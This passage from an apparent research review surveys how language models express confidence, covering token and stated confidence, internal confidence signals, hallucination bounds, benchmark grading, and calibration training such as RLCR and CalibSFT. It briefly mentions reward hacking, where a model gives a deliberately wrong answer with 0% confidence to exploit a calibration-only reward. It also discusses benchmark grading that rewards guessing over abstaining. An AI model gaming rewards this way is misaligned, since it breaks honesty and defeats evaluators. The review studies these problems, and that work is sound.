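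| *Calibration Is Not Enough*, nine models | Tokens of the answer | Token (ECE 0.280 against 0.384) | Token (AUROC 0.729 against 0.629) |
| Tao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Tokens of the whole response | Token (ECE 0.074 against 0.176) | Stated (AUROC 0.748 against 0.684) |

The second column resolves part of the conflict. The best-known result in favour of stated confidence, from Tian and colleagues, compares it with sampling agreement, because the services they used didn't provide token probabilities for every model. The result therefore isn't evidence about token confidence. The other studies also differ in their models, their questions and the tokens they scored.

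Kim and Kang found a further cause, which earlier studies had mostly overlooked. The probability of an answer depends on the text in front of it, so one answer can have many token confidences. To measure the effect, they ran their five models on four sets of questions, which makes 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Every model gave an answer and a stated confidence in response to the single-guess request from 2023. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on correctness fixed, and computed the probability of the answer's tokens in three contexts:

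- **Bare question.** The user's message contains the question and the word "Answer:", and the model's reply starts directly with the answer.
- **"Answer:" in the reply.** The user's message contains only the question, and the reply starts with "Answer:".
- **Original request.** The user's message asks for a guess and a probability, and the reply starts with "Guess:". The model had produced its answer in this context.

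| Score | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token, original request | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better than token confidence with the bare question, but token confidence does better with the original request, even though the answers are the same. Token AUROC rose in all 20 settings, so the context must have changed how the answers rank by token confidence, as well as raising that confidence overall.

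The context had large effects on ECE, but the ECE column doesn't show them because they went in opposite directions and cancelled out. Suppose every answer had the mean token confidence. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the bare question would give an error of 0.65 and the original request 0.07. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the errors would be 0.15 and 0.43. In the experiment, too, the original request gave better-calibrated token confidence in eight of the ten settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below.

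With the bare question, the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence averaged 0.304. Using the original request instead changed that difference by 0.287 on average within a setting, so for ECE the context mattered almost as much as the kind of confidence. For AUROC, the difference averaged 0.145 and the change 0.189. The change was statistically clear in 19 of the 20 settings for ECE and in 17 for AUROC. Under each measure, the kind of confidence that scored better switched in eight settings, counting only those where the result was clear in both contexts.

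Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess and nothing else. Adding it to the question, with no mention of confidence, raised token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Moving the word "Answer:" into the reply and asking for a probability each had little effect. This is probably because a model given only the question tends to reply in a full sentence. The short answer "Bobby Paterson" then gets a low probability because of its form, which obscures any uncertainty about the fact.

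The headline figures apply less when the prompt already asks for a short answer. When Kim and Kang started from a prompt that asked only for a short guess, moving to the original request changed the difference by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, with no clear flips. Studies that already ask for short answers, such as *Calibration Is Not Enough*, are therefore less affected than those that score answers after a bare question. The effect was also small for four of the five models when they answered multiple-choice questions with a letter. However, the effect did not shrink with model size, and ECE changed by between 0.34 and 0.36 in Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

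The grading rule can also affect the result. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, rather than accepting answers that contain it, changed the difference in ECE by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the original request. Using different methods to estimate ECE changed the difference by less than 0.03.

The experiment shows that a model doesn't have a single token confidence for each answer, so comparing one measure of it with the model's stated confidence can't establish which is better in general. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 earlier comparisons, which covered 15 methods of measuring token probability. Nine methods used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and six used one that did, though the papers didn't fully specify the context for four of the 15. Such studies can reach conflicting conclusions even if none of them made a mistake.

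It doesn't overturn the evidence that stated confidence is usually too high. The stated numbers never changed in the main experiment, and on average they had a higher ECE than token confidence in all three contexts. It also doesn't affect comparisons with sampling agreement, including the 2023 result. For Qwen3-32B, Tao and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.817 for agreement among ten further answers, compared with 0.689 for stated numbers and 0.688 for token confidence.

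To make a model withhold doubtful answers, Kim and Kang recommend computing token confidence in the prompt that produced the answer, and setting the threshold there too. A conversion from token confidence to accuracy that they fitted in one context worked badly in the other. In the original context, token confidence did better than stated confidence on both measures for their small open models. The experiment did not include closed models, long answers or models that think first, so it is unknown whether this result holds for them.

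## What inside the model produces the stated number

A model that writes "90%" may be reporting an internal estimate of how reliable its answer is. Or it may be imitating what people write after such an answer, which Xiong and colleagues suggested as a cause of overconfidence. It may also do both, by forming an estimate and expressing it in a way learned from human text.

Some evidence for imitation comes from training data. For each answer, *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) retrieved ten training examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the statement of confidence. It compared how much the two sets influenced the stated confidence and concluded that models partly mimic expressions of certainty. But even a model that estimates whether its answer is correct would have to learn from such examples how people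 express confidence, so their influence doesn't rule out such an estimate.

### A signal stored just after the answer

Researchers can look for an estimate by changing a model's internal values and checking whether the stated confidence changes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this mainly on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. The prompt contained a question, an answer Gemma had written earlier, a line break, and then an instruction to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

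A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it. At the line break, Gemma had therefore not yet reached the request for its confidence, and any confidence signal there must have formed without one. The researchers intervened at the line break in several ways, using the next token as a control:

- **Steering.** They averaged Gemma's internal values over 25 high-confidence answers and 25 low-confidence answers, all of them correct. Adding the difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it.
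- **Patching.** They replaced the answer's tokens with averaged values, and confidence collapsed to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original values at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring them at the control token recovered none.
- **Noising.** Replacing the values at the line break with an average partly disrupted the confidence ratings.
- **Swapping.** Copying the values from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

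These effects peaked around layers 21 to 26. Changes at the last token of the prompt, where Gemma produces its rating, had an effect only from about layer 30. This order suggests that Gemma stores a signal at the line break and retrieves it later.

Attention-blocking experiments support the same route. Kumaran and colleagues used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When they stopped the last token from attending to the question and answer, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than when they blocked the control token. Blocking the line break instead changed about 21%. With the longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, probably because the signal could also travel through the instructions in between.

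Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small showed a similar pattern. However, Magistral generates thinking text before answering, and adding noise to the line break had no effect in that model because the thinking text also carried the signal.

The experiments show that the signal forms before the request, but they don't quite show that it forms while the model is answering. Gemma was reading an answer it had written in response to a different prompt, which had mentioned confidence at the start. Kumaran and colleagues argue that reading an answer produces the same internal values as writing it, but this is strictly true only if the preceding text is the same.

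### More than token probabilities, but no more accurate

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal is just a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities, such as the average and minimum log probability, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the internal values at the line break explained another 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where Gemma predicts the answer's first token, did not change the stated confidence.

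Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the signal is a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But Gemma's stated confidence was worse than its average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

The signal may reflect how committed the model is to its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that internal values just after the answer predicted whether Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 would later abstain. Stated confidence also matched later decisions to keep or withhold an answer much better than it matched correctness. This evidence suggests that stated confidence reflects an internal state that affects behaviour but is only loosely related to correctness.

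### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model's internal values might still contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the number it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for one in base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often each model solved a problem in 50 attempts, then trained a linear probe to predict this rate from the internal values at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with measured accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating, with no solution.

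Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of internal values. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

This is weaker evidence of separation than it sounds. Qwen's internal vectors have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Perpendicular directions can also carry related information, just as height and weight are perpendicular axes on a chart even though taller people tend to be heavier.

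Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence. When they removed the accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explanatory power, and when they removed the confidence directions, an accuracy probe kept 72–96%. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets was 0.40. Accuracy and stated confidence are therefore largely separate in these internal values, though not unrelated.

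The angle also depends on how researchers define the directions and word the prompt. When Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the difference between average internal values for high and low cases, the cosine was +0.26 if the model only had to rate its confidence, and −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem. They suggest that reasoning contaminates the rating because the model mistakes effort for confidence. But the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they report taking the internal values at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning, so that reasoning can't explain the reversal.

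### Steering the stated number towards accuracy

Miao and Ungar gave the models the same questions with 11 different instructions, some of which urged extreme caution. They found a direction for steering confidence by comparing the models' internal values when the same question received high and low confidence ratings. Adding or subtracting this direction moved Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on trivia from 48% to as much as 88% or as little as 18%. A direction found with maths problems also shifted confidence on other subjects.

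They then used this direction to correct each rating:

1. The accuracy probe estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem.
2. The software looks up how strongly to steer to get that number, based on earlier tests with other questions.
3. The model states its confidence 50 times under that steering, and the software averages the results.

On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

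Much of the gain comes from the graded answers that the researchers used to train the probe. Steering makes the model repeat the probe's estimate, which the software could have shown to the user directly. Miao and Ungar don't report how well the probe's own estimates scored, so it is unclear whether steering improves on them.

### Readable information may go unused

Probes often predict whether an answer is correct better than stated confidence does. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia and found an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence, which is barely above chance, compared with 0.62 to 0.84 for probes at different positions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap for forecasts of future events. Both papers attribute the problem to reporting, since the information exists inside the model but isn't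 reflected in the stated number.

A probe learns from graded answers which internal patterns go with being right, but it can't establish that the model uses those patterns in the same way. Some of them may only indicate that a question is easy. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, found that probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence from the values at their control token, but changing those values had no effect on the rating.

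Miao and Ungar steered only the confidence direction, so their results don't show whether the models use the accuracy information. A stronger test would be to steer the accuracy direction and see whether the model's confidence or its decisions to abstain change.

### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

If the stated number were an estimate that a particular answer is right, it should change when the answer changes. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this with Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 30 answers to each question and, for each one, measured the probabilities the model gave to each possible confidence rating. For most pairs of answers, the two sets of probabilities were nearly identical. Tracing attention through the layers also showed that the rating drew less on the answer than on the question.

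Some of the sampled answers may have been different wordings of the same fact. Those should get the same confidence, so the test may make the rating seem less dependent on the answer than it is.

Seo and colleagues then trained the models to give different confidence to right and wrong answers. On trivia, Gemma's ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.062 and its AUROC rose from 0.527 to 0.774. They take this as evidence that ignoring the answer causes overconfidence. But the training directly rewarded higher confidence in right answers, so it would probably have improved these scores whatever caused the overconfidence.

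Wang and Stengel-Eskin, who introduced DINCO in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that overconfidence comes from suggestibility. An uncertain model relies on its context, so it tends to accept whatever answer the question presents. This would explain why several incompatible answers can each get high confidence.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

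Who appears to have given the answer also matters. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a multiple-choice question with one of its options as the answer. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Average confidence was higher for the assistant's answers with all three ways of measuring it:

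| Measure | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 points | +7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 points | +11.2 points |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +22.2 points |

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model reports more confidence in an answer because it appears to have chosen that answer. This can be reasonable if the model is usually right, but here the researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

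One recommended fix is to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. This lowered calibration error on average and removed much, but not all, of the overconfidence. Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the assistant gave the answers, and between 135% and 243% when the user did.

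### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence. They mainly used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. They selected wrong answers for which substituting the correct one sharply *lowered* the model's confidence, and traced which components caused the drop.

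Most of the effect came from a few MLPs and attention heads in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components were the same across three sets of questions. Only about three of the ten were also among the ten most important for recalling the answer.

In a further test, Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's wrong answers in four other ways. For example, when Qwen had wrongly given a man's occupation as "architect", the replacements were "politician" (correct), "political leader" (another accepted answer), "priest" (wrong) and "board game" (absurd). All four lowered Qwen's preference for high ratings by similar amounts. They conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, whether or not it is true.

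This result partly reflects how the researchers chose cases, because they picked ones in which the correct answer lowered confidence. When the correct answer raised confidence instead, the ten most important components were completely different. The models may therefore have some sensitivity to truth that this circuit doesn't capture.

Weakening the ten components reduced overconfidence. Steering Qwen on one set of factual questions cut its ECE from 0.492 to 0.111. In Llama, replacing the components' outputs with averages cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. Milder steering left Llama with a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), probably because the stronger change removed useful differences in confidence between answers along with the excess confidence. A standard rescaling of Llama's stated numbers, fitted to graded answers, reached an ECE of 0.008, so the experiment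 is more useful for locating a cause of overconfidence than for correcting it.

### Do the findings conflict?

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence collapsed when they erased the answer, while Seo and colleagues found that it barely changed when they replaced one answer with another. Both can be true if the stored signal reflects whether the question has a plausible answer but varies little between plausible answers. The studies also used different models. On trivia, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 in Gemma 3 27B but only 0.53 in the Gemma-2-9B that Seo and colleagues tested, so the larger model's confidence may depend more on its answer.

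Miao and Ungar's finding of separate directions doesn't contradict the evidence for a stored signal either, because their confidence prompt contained no answer. They measured the model's confidence that it would solve a problem, whereas Kumaran and colleagues studied confidence in an answer already given. Nobody has yet shown that the accuracy direction is perpendicular to the signal stored after an answer.

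The components that Zhao and colleagues identified act at the last token of the prompt, which is where Kumaran and colleagues found that the stored signal arrives. A model could therefore retrieve a signal of its commitment and then push the number upwards while writing it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) is consistent with this, since it suggests that calibration training mainly changes how a model translates an existing signal into a number. Zhao's and Kumaran's groups both tested Qwen2.5-7B, but they used different prompts, and neither traced the two steps together.

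## How training shapes a model's confidence

Pretraining usually leaves a model well calibrated over the meanings of its answers, and later training often makes it overconfident. But Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated base model must sometimes write plausible falsehoods, even if all its training text is true.

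### Why a calibrated base model writes falsehoods

The proof covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't cover arithmetic, because a model can learn how to add. Kalai and Vempala make five assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a fixed source, and each contains at most one arbitrary fact.
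- Every fact in the source is true.
- False statements of the same kind far outnumber true ones.
- After training, every statement that the training data didn't contain is equally likely to be true.
- The model is calibrated.

Here, calibration concerns how often a model writes a statement, rather than the usual question of how confident it is that the statement is true. If a calibrated model writes each of a thousand statements with a probability of one in a million, those statements together make up one in a thousand of the statements in the source.

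Suppose half of the posts about lunch in the source describe lunches that the training data doesn't mention. About half of a calibrated model's own lunch posts must then also describe lunches it has never read about. The model can't tell which of these unseen lunches are real, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of these posts will be false.

Nobody can count the facts missing from the training data, but the Good–Turing estimator puts their share at the share of training facts that appear exactly once. With 99% probability, the result is

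rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 6.2/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small if there is a lot of training data and falsehoods are vastly more numerous than truths.

The facts seen once in training only indicate how much the model has never seen, so the bound doesn't mean that the model gets those facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala show this with a calibrated model that has memorised every training fact. It repeats those facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. Its rate of falsehoods is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so calibration alone can't force a much higher rate.

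### An example with birthdays

Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, ignoring leap years. For birthdays, the bound above would therefore subtract 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and would usually imply nothing. *Innovation* (2026) points out that such bounds imply unavoidable errors only if the share of unseen facts exceeds the error terms.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that works for birthdays. It also allows for questions and for training data that contains "I don't know". Again with 99% probability,

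error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that give the only mention of a fact, and w is the number of wrong answers to each question. If a perfectly calibrated model learns from 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of someone's birthday, its error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%.

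This is an average that assumes each question comes up as often as it does in the training data. A user who asks only about celebrities' birthdays will see fewer errors, because those birthdays appear many times in the training data.

The proof treats the model as a classifier of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice the classifier's error rate. For birthdays that the training data never mentioned, the classifier can do little better than chance. It is wrong about half the time, so the model's own answers are nearly all wrong.

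### Does the proof make falsehoods inevitable?

Neither paper concludes that falsehoods are inevitable. Kalai and Vempala note that developers already reduce them with further training after pretraining, though this makes models somewhat less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues add that a model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". They describe a system that has a calculator and a fixed set of questions and answers, and never makes a mistake because it says "I don't know" to everything else. It isn't calibrated in the sense of the proof, because it writes "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the source text. The proof therefore shows that imitating text conflicts with telling the truth, but not that every language model must produce falsehoods. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can prevent falsehoods by never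 answering, so the trade-off is between avoiding falsehoods and answering more questions.

The proof in the 2023 paper doesn't imply that accurate confidence scores lead to falsehoods, though the paper's title could suggest it. Suppose a model says "I don't know" about every birthday it hasn't learned, and gives the others with 95% confidence and 95% accuracy. Its expected calibration error is zero, and it makes few false statements. It fails only the other kind of calibration, which requires a model to write about unfamiliar birthdays as often as people do.

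The assumptions also don't fully hold in practice. For example, many people eat the same lunch every day, so a model can guess some facts it hasn't seen. Kalai and Vempala prove weaker bounds that allow for some unevenness, and they concede that the minimum rate of falsehoods might be lower for real documents because they contain many facts.

Another limit is that unseen facts can't explain many of the errors that models make. Books and articles usually appear many times in training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suspect that the models lack the capacity to store them all. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one, probably because the model processes tokens and not letters. Unseen facts also don't explain the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found, since the models had encoded the facts they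 failed to recall.

### How grading rewards guessing

If models can avoid falsehoods by abstaining, developers should be able to train them to abstain. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the other might give partial credit.

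*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, uses two OpenAI models as an example. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first.

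The remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to take points off for wrong answers. If an error costs L points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only if p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets the penalty at

L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, an error has to cost 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for this case, which is a misprint.) The table gives the expected score for answers with three different chances of being right:

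| Threshold | Cost of an error | 60% chance | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues recommend adding such penalties to mainstream benchmarks and stating them in each question, because a model can adjust its caution only if it knows what an error costs. They tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four models. They also tested a simple check against errors, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table compares ordinary accuracy with the score when the question states that abstaining earns half a point, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1:

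| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Penalised score | Penalised score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy would leave it out. But when the grading includes the penalty, the check raises every model's score. Most of this reversal comes from applying the penalty, not from announcing it. When the grading applied a penalty that the question didn't mention, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Announcing the penalty helped mainly when there was no check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

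When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain from every question. They answered too often even though they had been given the rule.

These results show which behaviour each grading scheme favours, but not how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks, because the researchers didn't train any models under the two schemes. The argument also depends on developers choosing their models and training methods by benchmark scores, as Kalai and colleagues believe they do.

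### What preference tuning does to calibration

Training rewards affect a model more directly than benchmarks do. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed an early sign of their effect in calibration charts, which Kalai and Vempala reprint. On a multiple-choice test, the probabilities the pretrained model gave its answers closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning.

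Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it more accurate but overconfident. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. Pretraining favours a model that writes them 70% and 30% of the time, which makes it right 0.7² + 0.3², or 58% of the time. A reward for correct answers favours a model that always writes the first one, which makes it right 70% of the time. But its token probability for that answer is now 100%, so its token confidence is 30 points too high. A reward for pleasing people has the same effect if they prefer one of the answers.

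The model could still state an honest number after this change, but such a reward does not encourage it to. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which models that started out well calibrated became overconfident during reinforcement learning. In one of these, Leng and colleagues examined preference tuning. Their remedy was to include stated confidence when training the reward model, the second model that learns to predict people's choices. That remedy makes sense if reward models had been scoring confident text too highly.

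### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reasoning models usually get a simpler reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues changed this reward in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the squared error from the Brier score. A right answer with 100% confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with 100% confidence earns −1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

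p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the chance that its answer is right. That average is then p², which is 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being right and 0.25 for one with a 50% chance, so a model that states its confidence honestly still gains from finding better answers.

Without the first term, the reward would depend only on the squared error, and a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, allowed this.

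Not every strictly proper score can replace the squared error. With a logarithmic score, a model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, on average. It would do better to give an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. The squared error avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense:

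| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate model that rates its answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
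| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced accuracy very little and greatly improved both ECE and Brier score. The model trained only on correctness seems to have stated 100% confidence for practically every answer, since its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate on each group of questions. Its ECE on HotpotQA is therefore lower than the base model's because more of its answers are right, not because it is better at judging which ones are.

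The model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. With the reward but without the analysis, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. When the researchers asked the model trained on correctness alone to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE was 0.34.

After training on maths problems with RLCR, a model had the same ECE on maths as a separate rating model (0.10) but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78. On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR's calibration error stayed high, and models sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question. RLCR's lowest ECE, 0.03 on HotpotQA, came from questions with paragraphs in the prompt. There the model learned to notice missing evidence, which may be easier than noticing a gap in its own memory.

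### When the training data contains no doubt

Developers can train a model on examples that already contain suitable confidence numbers instead of using rewards. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B and registered the plan and the criteria for success before seeing any results. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence it would be taught to state for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

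Under the plan, training used only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it falsehoods. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to state 95% confidence whatever the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the experiment failed under its registered criteria.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled confidence numbers stayed at 0.501. The model stated 5% confidence for about half of its answers and 95% for nearly all the others. The 5% answers were right 22.3% of the time and the 95% answers 77.1% of the time, so the model had learned to sort its answers into two groups but not to give realistic probabilities. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. The wrong answers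 in the training data probably did not cause this drop, because accuracy fell just as much in the first attempt, which had left them out. The second result comes from one small model and one training run, and Cacioli decided to include all the questions only after seeing the first attempt fail.

### Confidence habits that survive reinforcement learning

A shortage of low confidence scores also limits reinforcement learning, because a model gets rewards only for the scores it writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three reasoning models for ten answers to each of a large set of maths questions. Many of the answers were wrong, but fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%. The researchers call this starting distribution of scores the confidence prior.

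They proved that the training signal for a number is proportional to the probability that the model writes it:

signal = probability of the number × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question, but states 95% confidence for 99% of its answers and 30% for the remaining 1%. Stating 30% instead of 95% would raise the expected reward by 0.65², or 0.42, but the training signal towards 30% is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42, or 0.004. If the model stated each number half the time, the signal would be 25 times as strong.

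Qwen3-8B still tended to give one of a few high confidence scores after RLCR training. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning, called CalibSFT. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 answers that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. The training set has equal numbers of examples at every confidence level. The model learns the confidence numbers from all the examples but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones.

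They tested this stage with five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and Rewarding Doubt. Rewarding Doubt rewards only the confidence, using a version of the logarithmic score. In these tests it started from a model already trained for correctness and left the reasoning as it was, which closes the loophole of answering wrongly on purpose. The table gives averages over eight sets of maths problems and eight sets on other subjects:

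| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: AUROC | Maths: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC | Other subjects: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.811 | 0.169 | 0.699 | 0.240 |
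| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 0.870 | 0.143 | 0.739 | 0.189 |

Starting with CalibSFT improved AUROC and ECE for all five methods and slightly raised average accuracy. These gains may not come entirely from a wider range of confidence values, because CalibSFT also trains the model on graded answers. On maths, CalibSFT alone, with no reinforcement learning, reduced ECE as much as RLCR did. On other subjects, it made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although the model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average.

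Wang and colleagues say that AUROC did not improve during RLCR training, and conclude that RLCR only moves probability between the few confidence values the model uses most. This doesn't fit well with their own test results, where RLCR raised AUROC on maths from 0.719 to 0.824. A narrow starting range of confidence values seems to slow a model in learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but doesn't seem to prevent it.

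All of this training used maths problems, and the improvement carried over only partly. On other subjects, none of the five methods reached an ECE below 0.17, with or without CalibSFT.

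## How well current models judge their own answers

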